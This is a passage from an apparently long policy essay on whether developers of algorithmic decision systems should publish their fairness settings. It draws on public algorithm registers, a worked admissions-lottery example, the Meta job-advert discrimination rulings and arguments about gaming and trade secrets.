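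In the Netherlands, *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (MinBZK, 2024), a consultation version from the interior ministry, defines the fields. One field, *Afwegingen* ("considerations"), covers the advantages and disadvantages of using the algorithm, the alternatives and any ethical considerations. The instructions give the example of a car that scans number plates for unpaid parking. The higher risk of wrong fines is said to be justified because the car can check more vehicles than a human inspector, and drivers can appeal. This example explains a trade-off in deciding whether to use the algorithm, but not in deciding how to tune it. The risk management field mentions discrimination as one possible risk.

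| Information | British standard | Dutch register |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment and method | "Measures taken" after a fairness test | General fields on risks and technical operation |
| Metric and reason | Agency picks the metric; no prompt for a reason | No field |
| Target and tolerance | No field, but one appears in the fictional example | No field |
| Effect on each group | Performance for subgroups | No field |
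| Rejected options | Alternatives to the tool | Alternatives to using the algorithm |
| Who decided | Role of the official accountable for the tool | Organisation and contact details |
| Exact value | No field | No field |
| Code and data | Link to the data | Links to the code and data |

Canada has two instruments. Federal departments complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns an impact level from I to IV, which determines the safeguards that apply. Its questions about bias mostly concern procedure, such as whether the department has a documented process for testing its data. A published assessment can therefore show that this process exists without revealing the results or how large a gap between groups the department accepts. Canada also announced a federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) lists the register's fields, which include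 each system's description, users, status, capabilities, data sources, results and developer, but nothing on fairness.

Germany's registers have even less room for a fairness disclosure. According to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), the two platforms it examined lack detailed fields for risks and impacts and mainly promote government innovation.

### How full the registers are

The British and Dutch registers are growing quickly. Britain's had 59 records in May 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. The Dutch register had 123 entries in 2023, according to a parliamentary answer on Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's site for official notices. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard*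 (2026) shows 1,034 in July 2025 and 1,450 in June 2026.

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. It checked for 23 kinds of information and distinguished fields that a register lacks from fields that agencies leave blank. The 133 British records had more than 99% of the available fields filled in, and the 1,507 Dutch records were about 84% complete. The American federal inventory, with 3,611 records, had the most fields, 21 of the 23, but an average completion rate of only 54.9%.

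A high completion rate can simply mean that a register has few fields. Singapore's records were 100% complete, but they had only eight fields, whereas the average American record had about eleven and a half filled in. Britain's high rate is probably partly due to its review process. A central team checks that each record is clear and complete before publishing it, though it does not verify the tool itself. In the Netherlands, no law yet requires agencies to fill in the fields, although a draft bill on Internetconsultatie.nl would create a duty to publish. In the Algoritmeregister's user survey, respondents asked for fewer empty and badly completed fields.

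Fairness was not one of the 23 items, so these percentages don't measure how often agencies disclose a fairness setting, and a record can be complete without mentioning fairness. The comparison also seems to undercount what the British standard covers. Das and Guha found fields for risks only in the Dutch and American registers, and fields for appeals only in the American one, but the British guidance has sections for both risks and appeals.

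Nobody knows how many systems are missing from the Dutch register. An EU-wide inventory contained 168 records of Dutch systems, and Das and Guha could match only nine of them to entries in the register. They may have overlooked some matches, since the same system can appear under different names.

A long register entry can still omit the most important part, the impact assessment. In 2022, two English police forces published a record for a planned domestic abuse tool, meant to help officers "effectively grade the risk of future harmful incidents". The record lists 46 risk factors but has no impact assessment, which the forces promised to add before they used the tool. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, found that as of 2025 nobody had updated the record. They learned only from other sources that the forces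 had put the tool on hold.

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied a Dutch city's entry for software that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The entry covers the data, the legal basis, the caseworker's role and the complaints procedure. It also gives information about freedom of information requests and states that the city has assessed the effects on privacy and fundamental rights. The researchers held workshops, interviews and surveys with eight people from the city, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices. With their help, they identified hazards that the entry alone would not have revealed, including wrongly denied benefits and decisions that people could not contest.

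These registers mostly don't cover private companies. Pi and colleagues found no European register for private-sector systems, although the EU's AI Act provides for registering high-risk ones. A company could publish its fairness settings in its annual report, on its website or on the application form. The form reaches the people the system affects, while an annual report mainly reaches investors.

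### A specimen for the training programme

A notice that applicants can understand will not contain enough detail for an auditor. A British study therefore recommended two tiers of information, one for the general public and one for experts, as Data in government's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (2021) explains. The current *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021) has one sheet for the public tier and eight for the expert tier.

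The training programme could do the same for its 28% lottery. Its notice to applicants might read:

> A computer program uses your application to estimate how likely you are to finish the course, and puts you in the top, middle or lowest band. We offer a place to everyone in the top two bands. That alone would admit 80 of every 100 applicants from group A and 50 of every 100 from group B. We think that gap is too large, so we also hold a draw for applicants from group B in the lowest band. The draw gives a place to 28 of every 100 entrants, so we admit 64 of every 100 applicants from group B in total. We expect about 3 in 10 of the people admitted through the draw to finish the course. Applicants from group A in the lowest band cannot enter the draw, even though their estimated chances of finishing are the same. We have enough room, so nobody loses a place because of the draw. You can ask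 us which band you are in, correct mistakes in your application and ask a member of staff to review our decision.

The version for experts might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Adjustment | Lottery for applicants from B in the lowest score band |
| Metric and reason | Impact ratio. We can count selection rates for every applicant, but we never learn whether the people we reject would have finished. |
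| Target and tolerance | At least 0.80, from the four-fifths benchmark. Without the lottery the ratio is 0.625. |
| Method and value | We admit the top two bands and a random 28% of B's lowest band (140 of 500). The model is unchanged. |
| Effect on B | Selection rate rises from 50% to 64% and true positive rate from 70.6% to 78.8%. The share of those admitted who finish falls from 72.0% to 62.8%. |
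| Effect on A | Selection rate stays at 80%, true positive rate at 91.3% and share finishing at 78.8%. The 200 people in A's lowest band cannot enter the lottery. |
| Effect on accuracy | Falls from 74.0% to 71.2%. Sampling error alone puts the fall between 1.6 and 4.0 points. |
| Expected outcomes | Of the 140 people admitted by lottery, 42 finish and 98 drop out. This is an estimate, because we have never admitted anyone from this band. |
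| Options rejected | Turning away 175 people from A's middle band (accuracy 72.25%), because about 105 of them would have finished. A 60% lottery (68.0%), because too many people would drop out. A new entrance test (75.4%), until results from the lottery show whether its predictions for the lowest band are right. |
| Who decided | The board, on the director's recommendation |
| Code and data | Code on request; applicants' records to an independent auditor only |
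| Next review | After each intake |

The notice leaves out the impact ratio, the accuracy figures and the rejected options because they would not help anyone decide whether to apply or appeal. It does disclose that people with the same score get different treatment, which the programme might most like to leave out. The weakest entry in the expert version is the reason for the target, because a benchmark from employment law does not explain why a gap of 16 percentage points is acceptable in job training.

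### Before launch, at each change or on request

Publishing before launch lets people object while the developer can still change the setting, but at that stage the effects are only predictions. The training programme cannot know until the course ends whether 42 of the 140 lottery winners will finish. It could publish the target, method and reasons before it opens applications, then add the measured effects after each intake. Under the British guidance, agencies publish a record once they pilot or deploy a tool, and keep earlier drafts internal. Dutch agencies may list algorithms that are still in development, but they don't have to.

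Developers can file a disclosure early without publishing it early. In China, companies must register many public-facing algorithms with the regulator before launch and report changes within ten working days. Pi and colleagues note that companies submit detailed technical information, but the public sees only basic facts such as the company's name and the algorithm's name, type and purpose.

A disclosure soon becomes misleading if nobody updates it. British agencies must update a record after a substantive change, such as moving from a pilot to a full service or adding new training data. But each agency decides what counts as substantive, and faces no deadline or penalty. An agency could easily treat raising a lottery from 28% to 40% as routine.

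The effect of a setting can also change while the setting stays the same. Suppose that next year B's 1,000 applicants include 150 people in the top band, 250 in the middle and 600 in the lowest, while A's applicants are as before. The 28% lottery now admits 168 people, B's selection rate is 56.8% and the impact ratio drops to 0.71. Restoring it to 0.8 would take a 40% lottery. If the programme had published only the 28% figure, its disclosure would need no correction even though it was now missing its target. The programme should therefore publish an update whenever it changes the lottery or the ratio leaves the tolerance. Yap and Lim acknowledge that even an annual report can miss shifts in the data between reports.

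Disclosure on request takes the least preparation and lets a developer tailor the answer to the person asking. During the British pilot, agencies were to share the expert tier only on request; now they publish both tiers by default. Waiting for requests saves little time, since most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. People can also ask only about systems they know exist, so even a developer that gives details only on request would have to announce that it has adjusted the system.

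## Why should the public be told?

The training programme could keep its 28% lottery private, or show it only to a regulator. Publishing it would take staff time, and the 200 people in A's lowest band would learn that applicants from B with the same score have a chance that they do not. Advocates of publication give three reasons for accepting such drawbacks: people have a claim to know the reasons for rules that bind them, they cannot challenge a choice they cannot see, and outsiders find mistakes and better options that developers miss.

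### Legitimacy

The argument from legitimacy has four steps:

1. A fairness setting, such as the lottery, distributes benefits and burdens.
2. The data cannot determine the right setting, so somebody chooses it partly on moral grounds, and reasonable people disagree about those grounds.
3. People who have to live with such a choice have a claim to reasons that they can examine.
4. They cannot examine reasons that the developer keeps private.

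Most of the dispute is about the third step. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls defended a version of it for society's basic institutions. He required principles of justice to be public, meaning that everyone knows them and knows that everyone else accepts them. This publicity condition excludes arrangements that work only while people misunderstand them. The managers of the training programme would fail a similar test if they could think of no defence of the lottery they would be willing to give an applicant from group A.

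Health insurers that refuse to pay for some treatments are a case closer to decision systems. Because people disagree about how to ration care, Norman Daniels and James Sabin looked for a fair procedure instead of a correct principle in *Limits to Health Care* (1997). Under what they called "accountability for reasonableness", an insurer publishes its decisions and its reasons, which must be ones that fair-minded people would consider relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited money. Patients can appeal, and somebody makes sure that the insurer follows the procedure. By this standard, "a larger lottery would admit too many people who drop out" is a good reason for stopping at 28%, and the four-fifths benchmark, borrowed from employment law, is a poor one.

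Reuben Binns extended this kind of reasoning to software in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018). Public reason is the idea that people with power over others should justify how they use it on grounds that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. Binns applies it both to the evidence behind a system's predictions and to the values in its design. A bank would have to defend its choice of fairness metric as well as its claim that its credit score predicts repayment.

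The main objection is that Rawls's theory is about governments. He did not apply his principles directly to the internal rules of churches, universities or firms. A private lender makes no laws, and a rejected applicant can try another lender.

But Daniels and Sabin wrote about private insurers, whose members often cannot switch because an employer chose the plan. The argument's strength seems to depend on whether people need what the firm controls and whether they can get it elsewhere. If most employers in a town screen applicants with the same software, an applicant who fails at one will probably fail at the others. The argument therefore applies fully to a benefits agency and nearly as well to a dominant hiring platform, but only weakly to a small company that sorts its own job applications.

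Legitimacy also does not guarantee a good rule. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, describe an approach in which a system gains legitimacy from an open process. They see it as an advantage that this kind of fairness does not depend on the system's results, so biased data cannot undermine it. This independence is also a weakness, because a police force could explain with complete candour a risk score it had trained on biased arrest records without making the score any less biased.

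### Contestability

A rejected applicant can make two kinds of complaint. The first is that the programme applied its rule wrongly, perhaps by recording the wrong exam mark. The applicant needs only their own file to make this complaint. The second is that the rule itself is wrong, for example because the lottery should include A's lowest band or should admit 60%. Nobody can make the second complaint without knowing the rule, and an applicant cannot work out the rule from a single rejection. If people should be able to challenge the rules behind consequential decisions, somebody has to publish those rules.

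*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) argues that European law gives people some rights to an explanation of automated decisions, but no right to know in advance which fairness objective a developer chose, why, or how large a bias it considers acceptable. A draft technical standard would make developers record these choices, but only the authorities would see the record.

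One well-known challenge succeeded without any disclosure, which seems to count against the argument. In 2022 and 2023 the campaign group Global Witness paid Facebook to show real job adverts in several countries, without asking it to favour either sex. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men made up 90.9% of the audience for typically male jobs such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for typically female jobs such as preschool teacher. Global Witness and women's rights groups took the results to the equality bodies of the Netherlands and France.

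In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights held that the tests created a presumption of indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, and that Facebook's owner, Meta, had failed to rebut it. The Institute also found that Meta has a duty to monitor its system for stereotyping and to counteract it, according to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, a summary by the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira. France's Défenseur des Droits, or Defender of Rights, also found indirect discrimination in October 2025. Neither case depended on a published setting. Once the complainants had shown a large gap, Meta had to explain it.

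People can sometimes challenge a tuning choice by its effects alone, but Global Witness could test Facebook's job adverts only because anyone can buy an advert there and see the age and gender of the people it reached. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at one of the groups behind the Dutch case, said in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* in October 2026 that they suspected ethnicity mattered too, but the results showed only gender and age. Testing a bank's credit model the same way would take hundreds of fake loan applications, which could be a crime. And a woman who never sees an advert for a mechanic's job has no rejection to complain about.

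Meta had already changed how it delivers job, housing and credit adverts in the United States. In Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, a campaigner at Global Witness called it "outrageous" that Meta had not done the same elsewhere. If Meta had published even one line listing the countries where it had made the change, European users could have learned that a remedy existed and that they were not getting it.

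### Correction

One argument for disclosure is that outsiders can help correct a system's flaws, and this argument does not depend on anyone's rights. Developers try only some of the possible models and measure only some of the effects. Outsiders know different things and have less reason to be satisfied with the result, so they will catch some of what developers miss, provided they know what the developer was aiming for.

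Meta's American adjustment is a good test, because part of it is public. In 2022 Meta settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice by agreeing to narrow the gaps in who sees housing adverts. Under the settlement, a gap is roughly the share of an advert's showings that would have to move from one group to another to match the mix of eligible users. Among adverts shown at least 1,000 times, the gap must be at most 10% between men and women for 91.7% of adverts, and between racial groups for 81%. Meta meets these targets by changing how much it bids, on the advertiser's behalf, to show the advert to particular users.

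*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found three weaknesses just by analysing the terms. The targets count showings instead of people, so an advert that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced. The targets also give every advert the same weight, whatever the size of its audience. Using data on 32,867 political adverts, Imana and colleagues calculated that exempting the largest 19% would leave 78.9% of all showings outside the race target. The terms allow this, though the study did not find that Meta does it. The third weakness is that the terms do not prevent levelling down.

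They then bought 36 pairs of identical adverts and had Meta apply the adjustment to one of each pair. On average, the adjusted adverts reached 9.82% fewer people, and reaching each person cost 12.02% more. In four of six comparisons using an advert for a hair product, both groups saw the advert less often. Finally, they tried a simpler method, splitting a $20 budget equally between Black men, Black women, white men and white women and running a separate campaign for each. In the vast majority of tests, this reached more people in every group than Meta's method did for the same money.

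The study used small adverts that ran for a day, so the percentages may not hold for large campaigns. Imana and colleagues also had to estimate the mix of eligible users from the results of the adjusted adverts, which nearly guarantees that those adverts look close to the target. This estimate doesn't affect the figures for reach and cost.

Meta has voluntarily extended the adjustment to job and credit adverts, but has not published targets for them. When the researchers labelled the hair-product advert as a housing advert, 43% to 44% of its showings went to Black users. When they labelled it as a job or credit advert, the figure was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% with no adjustment. An outsider could call a gap that size a failure for housing adverts, but nobody outside Meta can tell whether the system is missing its target for job and credit adverts or has a looser one.

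Meta's official reviewer was in a worse position than the academics to discover that the adjustment reduced reach. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays with the Justice Department's consent, receives totals from Meta every four months and recalculates the gaps. It gets no information about costs and runs no test adverts, so it could not have discovered the reduction. A sceptic could accept all this and still prefer restricted disclosure, since a regulator with access to Meta's own data should find more than academics with $20 adverts. A reviewer with stronger powers might have discovered the reduction, so the case for publication rests partly on the weakness of reviewers.

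Developers can make some corrections without involving outsiders. For example, *The need for transparent demographic group trade-offs in Credit Risk* reports that letting a person see and choose the trade-offs between groups, instead of imposing strict equality, raised overall accuracy by 9.5% on two standard data sets.

### The limits of transparency

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), the best-known critique of transparency, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that seeing inside a system does not bring the power to change it, and that transparency loses its purpose if nothing happens after a revelation. The Facebook cases support them. The Dutch decision is not legally binding, although Dotto reports that a court would have to consider it. The French body could only recommend changes. It gave Meta three months to report what action it had taken, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French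 rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, and Meta replied that it disagreed and was considering its options. A table on a company's website is unlikely to compel a change if two official findings of discrimination cannot.

Daniels and Sabin anticipated this problem, which is why publication is only one of their four conditions. A disclosure gives people something to appeal against, but someone still has to hear the appeal. The training programme's notice offers applicants a review by a staff member, who can correct a wrong exam mark but probably cannot change the lottery. A complaint about the rule should therefore go to the board that approved it.

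Ananny and Crawford also object that transparency makes individuals responsible for finding information, interpreting it and acting on it. Someone who applies for forty jobs will not read a fairness report for each one. This is a strong objection to disclosure as a substitute for regulation, but a weaker one to disclosure as an aid to organisations that act for many people at once. Campaign groups brought the Facebook cases, and university researchers tested the housing adjustment. Napolitano mentions one important European case that began with an individual, who challenged a refusal of credit based on a score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. But few people who are refused credit go to court.

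*Transparency as design publicity* (Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò, 2021) argues that developers can justify a system without revealing how it works inside, by publishing its goal, how they measure success and the evidence that they achieve it. This is enough for most of the argument from legitimacy, as long as the goal includes a number. The managers could truthfully write that they want to admit more people from B without setting too many of them up to fail. That statement fits a 10% lottery, with an impact ratio of 0.69, just as well as a 60% lottery, with a ratio of 1, so readers who do not know the tolerance cannot tell which they are being asked to accept. Correction can require more detail, since a researcher looking for a better method has to know which method the developer used.

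Finally, being open about aims can make agreement harder. Diane Coyle and Adrian Weller, in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges* (2020), point out that policymakers often leave conflicting aims vague so that people who disagree can support the same policy. Machine learning forces them to state their objectives. Three members of the training programme's board might all vote for the 28% lottery, one because it meets the four-fifths benchmark, one because it keeps the expected number of dropouts below 100, and one because it will show how people in the lowest band actually do. They might never approve a lottery if they had to settle on a single official reason for it.

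The board could publish the number and all three reasons. The software needs an exact percentage, so if the board keeps its aim vague, an engineer will choose the number instead. Publication does increase the political risk, though. "Programme expects 98 lottery winners to drop out" would make an unpleasant headline, and managers can avoid it by not holding a lottery. If developers have to disclose only their fairness adjustments, those who make none have nothing to explain.

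### Why single out fairness?

A system built without regard to fairness still reflects choices about who bears its errors. For example, according to Napolitano, Meta defended its job adverts to the French body by saying that it simply tries to reach the people most interested in an advert, like a sports brand that advertises in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one. Meta doesn't let advertisers target job adverts by gender. But Bannor said the company accepted at the Dutch hearing that its system uses gender, along with age, interests and location, to decide who sees what.

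The comparison with advertising in a sports magazine has some force, because advertisers want clicks and most people lose nothing by missing an advert that doesn't interest them. But a woman who likes sport can buy the magazine, whereas she cannot ask Facebook to show her the adverts for mechanics' jobs that it predicts she will ignore. That prediction may be based partly on how other women behaved.

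Maximising clicks can also turn a small difference in interest into a large difference in opportunity. According to Imana and colleagues, Meta ranks competing adverts by multiplying each bid by the estimated chance that the user will respond, then adding a quality score. Suppose a garage bids €1 per click, and the system estimates that 2% of men and 1.6% of women will click. Leaving quality aside, showing the advert is worth 2 cents for a man and 1.6 cents for a woman. If the best rival advert is worth 1.8 cents for both, the garage's advert is shown to every man and no woman, although the estimated chance of a click is only a fifth lower for women.

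Raising the bid by 25% for women would bring its value up to 2 cents, and both groups would see the advert. That 25% is a hand-tuned fairness parameter. If Meta had to disclose only such parameters, it would have to publish the 25% but not the ranking formula that excluded women.

Accuracy involves a similar choice. The training programme's original rule gets the most decisions right, but accuracy gives equal weight to rejecting a finisher and admitting a dropout. Suppose the managers thought rejecting a finisher was three times as bad. Of every ten people in the lowest band, three would finish and seven would drop out. Rejecting all ten would then count as nine points of harm and admitting them as seven, so the programme would admit everyone. The gap between A and B would disappear and accuracy would fall to 60%, even though no one had set a fairness parameter.

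Wu and colleagues treat this ratio between the two kinds of error as an ethical choice that developers should be able to justify. They put it above ten to one for cancer screening. Hertweck and colleagues also consider measuring the decision maker's own benefit a value judgement, because organisations usually have several goals and any formula simplifies them.

Many people think that a rule that explicitly depends on group membership, as the lottery does, needs a special justification. This is a reasonable case for treating fairness adjustments differently, but it is equally a reason to require more explanation of group-specific rules with other purposes, such as Meta's system, which used gender to get clicks.

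A disclosure duty that covered only efforts to narrow gaps between groups would also miss deliberate exclusion. Boursorama's *Ni femmes, ni profils "exotiques"* (2026) reports that former employees accuse a start-up in Alsace of building recruitment software to screen out women, older people and people of African origin. The company denies it. If the accusation is true, somebody set a rule by hand to widen the gaps. A company that did this would be unlikely to announce it, but a general duty to publish results by group would force it to reveal the gap or lie about it.

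### What a wider duty would cost

A sensible disclosure rule would cover any choice that substantially changes a group's selection rate or error rates, whether the developer made it for fairness, accuracy or profit. Requiring developers to disclose every number they set by hand would be unworkable, because they choose dozens of technical values, such as how quickly a model learns, and most make little difference to who gets a job or a loan.

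To apply that limit, developers would have to find out which choices matter. If a system has ten hand-set values, each with two plausible alternatives, changing one value at a time takes 20 extra runs, while testing every combination takes 59,049. A workable duty would therefore require only the one-at-a-time tests, even though they can miss values that matter only in combination. Testing a different cut-off takes almost no work, but a different training objective means training the model again.

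For many developers, the larger burden would be getting data about groups. A developer who equalises results between groups has usually measured those results already, but one who only maximises accuracy may never have recorded anyone's ethnicity and would need that information under a wider duty. Developers could ask people for it, which intrudes on privacy, or estimate it, as Meta does when it infers race from surnames and postcodes, which introduces errors. A wider duty would also meet more resistance over trade secrets, because commercial objectives are more sensitive than fairness settings.

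Under a less demanding version, every developer would report the same few facts: what the system maximises, how it weighs the two kinds of error, the selection rate of each group, and any adjustment for fairness. The training programme could report in three lines that its original rule maximises correct decisions, counts both errors equally, and selects 80% of A and 50% of B. The managers would then have to defend that 30-point gap in public even if they never held a lottery.

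## Would publication invite gaming or expose trade secrets?

Most fairness settings are of little use to applicants or competitors. Organisations that keep their decision systems secret often say that applicants would otherwise game them, using inside knowledge to get decisions they do not deserve. Companies add that competitors would copy work they had not paid for. Both worries are reasonable for some kinds of information.

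### How gaming works

A decision system can rarely measure the quality that its deployer is looking for. The training programme wants people who will finish, but it can see only things like exam marks and attendance records. These are proxies, or stand-ins, for the ability to finish. The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg, in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency*, argue that disclosing a proxy can lead to serious gaming only under four conditions:

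1. The proxy matches the desired quality only loosely.
2. People can change how they score on it.
3. The better decision is worth more to them than the change costs.
4. The change does not make them any more suitable.

The disclosure must also tell people something new. Nobody needs a published model to learn that lenders care about income.

If a law school announces that it interviews only applicants who score above a certain mark on the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, applicants will study harder for the test. Cofone and Strandburg point out that this is harmful only if the studying does nothing for their prospects as law students. If it makes them better students, the school gains from publishing its rule.

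Applicants can also use a disclosure to correct a mistake. If a hiring system wrongly marks down résumés that suggest the applicant is a woman, a qualified woman who knows this can remove those clues and, unlike an applicant who games the system, get an interview she deserves.

Accurate proxies are usually hard to game. A charity that wants committed staff could look for five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, and few uncommitted people would do that much unpaid work to get a job. A single ten-hour stint would be easier to fake, but it would also be a poor sign of commitment. The exceptions are proxies that are accurate only by accident. If the police identify gang members by who visits a particular hideout, the gang can meet somewhere else.

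### What an applicant could do with a fairness setting

Suppose the training programme's model awards points and puts anyone with at least 50 in the middle band or higher. It gives ten points for attending a free two-hour taster session, because people who attended in the past were keener than average. An applicant with 42 points who knows this feature weight and the cut-off can work out that attending will move them out of the lowest band, though it will hardly change their chance of finishing.

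Knowing the programme's fairness metric or its tolerance does not help applicants game the system. An applicant who reads that the impact ratio must be at least 0.8 cannot do anything about a figure calculated from 2,000 people. Developers use a weight λ during training, before the applicant applies. The effects on each group and the options that the managers rejected are equally hard to exploit.

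In theory, a large group could exploit a tolerance. Suppose a campaign persuades 500 more people from B to apply, and all of them land in the lowest band. B now has 1,500 applicants, so a selection rate of 64% gives it 960 places. Applicants in the top two bands take 500 of these, and the lottery has to admit 460 of the 1,000 people in the lowest band. Each entrant's chance has risen from 28% to 46% because more people with poor prospects applied. But the campaign would need hundreds of people who wanted the training, and the managers could notice and change the rule.

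### False claims of group membership

Rules that treat groups differently are easier to game. Cofone and Strandburg consider it safe to disclose that a system uses a trait people cannot alter, except in the rare case where they can fake the data. The lottery would be such a case if the application form relied on applicants to state their own group. Each of the 200 people in A's lowest band would have no chance of a place if they answered honestly and a 28% chance if they claimed to belong to B.

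If all 200 lied, the lottery would have 700 entrants and admit 196 of them, including 56 from A, of whom about 17 would finish. If the programme had instead fixed the number of lottery places at 140, applicants from A would take 40 of them from B. With 196 lottery admissions, the programme's statistics would also be wrong. They would show that it admitted all 800 applicants from A and 696 of 1,200 from B, an impact ratio of 0.58, when the true ratio was 0.75.

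The managers would probably notice that A no longer had anyone in its lowest band. Preventing the lies is harder, because official documents usually record a person's age and sex but often not their ethnicity or sexual orientation, and demanding proof of those would be intrusive.

Withholding the 28% figure would not help, because even a bare statement that the programme favours members of B gives applicants a reason to claim membership falsely. But a developer who reweights the training data or adds a fairness penalty can usually publish the details safely, because the finished model need not use group membership. If it doesn't, lying about membership gains an applicant nothing, although it could distort the data for the next round of training.

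### Can publishing the rules improve decisions?

Secrecy does not stop people from trying to game a system, and it can make them guess badly. Suppose a programme wants to admit everyone whose true score is at least 50. It knows that anyone can buy coaching that adds five points without making them more likely to finish, so it sets the cut-off at 55. If it publishes the cut-off, people with true scores of 50 to 54 buy the coaching and get in, while people below 50 see that coaching cannot help them. The programme then admits exactly the people it wanted.

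Now suppose the programme keeps the cut-off secret and applicants assume it is 50. People with scores of 50 to 54 see no need for coaching, so the programme rejects them. People with scores of 45 to 49 pay for coaching and get rejected anyway.

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues call the extra error that results from secrecy the "price of opacity". They proved a condition under which this error is positive, which makes publishing the better policy. Publishing has a drawback too, since in the example people who were already good enough have to buy coaching to prove it.

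*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2022), by Qiaochu Wang and colleagues, describes another way publishing can help. In their model, a firm judges people partly on features that make them more productive and partly on features that only correlate with productivity. Once the firm publishes its rule, everyone fakes the second kind, so those features stop being informative. Able people then work on the features that make them more productive in order to stand out. Under some conditions the firm's predictions become more accurate than under secrecy, though the applicants may be worse off because they have to make the extra effort. In the training programme, everyone would attend the taster session, so the managers might move its ten points to a preparatory course that helps people finish.

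Both results come from models in which people respond rationally to what they know, and neither is about fairness settings. *Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents* (2023), by Andrew Estornell and colleagues, does study fairness, and it found that when people can manipulate their data, a system trained to be fair can end up less fair than an ordinary one. This happened when the system had reached fairness by becoming stricter with the better-off group, but not when it had become more inclusive.

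Suppose, for example, that the training programme's managers had levelled down by turning away 175 people from A's middle band, which would also give an impact ratio of 0.8. Those 175 people would have a strong reason to get coaching. If 100 of them reached the top band, A's selection rate would rise from 62.5% to 72.5% and the ratio would fall to 0.69. The lottery takes no places from A, so it doesn't create this incentive to get coaching.

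### Who should have to justify secrecy?

Cofone and Strandburg concluded in 2019 that secrecy is justified much less often than people assume, and in 2026 they proposed a test for deciding when to override it. They treat the use of a decision system as a principal-agent problem, in which the organisations that build and use the system (the agents) act on behalf of the public (the principal) but have interests of their own. An agency that has bought a poor system, or an employer that has tolerated a biased one, has a strong incentive to claim that disclosure would lead to gaming. Cofone and Strandburg therefore want evidence before anyone accepts that claim.

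Their evidence is the system's error profile, meaning how often it makes each kind of mistake in each group. They would require organisations to publish this for all socially important systems, together with the share of each group that gets the favourable decision. Neither figure helps an applicant to cheat or a competitor to copy the model. What happens next depends on the profile:

- If both kinds of error are rare in every group, there is little sign of a problem, and claims of secrecy are at their most credible.
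- If both kinds are common, the organisation should disclose nearly everything. Gaming can hardly spoil a system that is already so inaccurate, and there is not much innovation to protect.
- If the system falls between these extremes and its errors are lopsided or differ between groups, the law should presume that more disclosure is due unless the organisation can justify the pattern.

Further disclosure could come in stages, and the more sensitive parts could go only to an auditor, a regulator or a court.

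The training programme's error profile looks like this:

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Group A | Group B without the lottery | Group B with the 28% lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among people who would finish (turned away) | 8.7% | 29.4% | 21.2% |
| Among people who would not finish (admitted) | 54.8% | 28.6% | 48.6% |
| Among all applicants | 23.0% | 29.0% | 34.6% |

This profile would trigger the presumption with or without the lottery. Without it, B's finishers are more than three times as likely as A's to be turned away. The lottery narrows the gap between the groups on each kind of error but widens the gap in total errors. Yet the programme's score is calibrated, and the managers have hidden nothing. Chouldechova, and separately Kleinberg and colleagues, proved that when base rates differ, some such gaps are unavoidable unless prediction is perfect. A test based on error profiles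 will therefore flag many honest developers as well as dishonest ones.

That is tolerable if the only consequence is having to explain. To justify the table, the managers would have to say which errors they tried to equalise, how far they went and why they stopped at 28%, which amounts to disclosing their fairness settings. Cofone and Strandburg's test starts from results alone, but it could lead to much the same disclosure as a direct duty to publish the settings.

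The test can also help check whether a lender's fear of gaming is sincere. Gaming leads to undeserved approvals. A lender that already approves many people who will default, and rarely refuses anyone who would repay, has not shown much concern about undeserved approvals, so its objection is hard to believe. The objection is more plausible from a lender that approves few people who will default, even though it refuses many who would repay.

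Since deployers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have done, Cofone and Strandburg would accept error rates estimated from test data if the organisation explained its method. They would treat the lack of any estimate as a warning sign.

### What a competitor could copy

The EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment quotes the legal definition of a trade secret. The information must be secret, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company can easily keep a tolerance secret, but its commercial value is less clear. A competitor who learns that the training programme accepts an impact ratio of 0.8 learns about a policy, not how to predict who will finish. Publishing the tolerance may embarrass the company, but that does not mean a competitor could profit from it.

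A value of λ is even less useful to copy because its effect depends on the model and the data. The training programme's lottery starts at a λ of 0.2, and a λ of 0.21 gives it a 60% lottery. Suppose a competitor has the same numbers of applicants, but only 20% of those in its lowest band would finish, instead of 30%. Its lottery would start at a λ of 0.3, so copying the value of 0.21 would give it no lottery.

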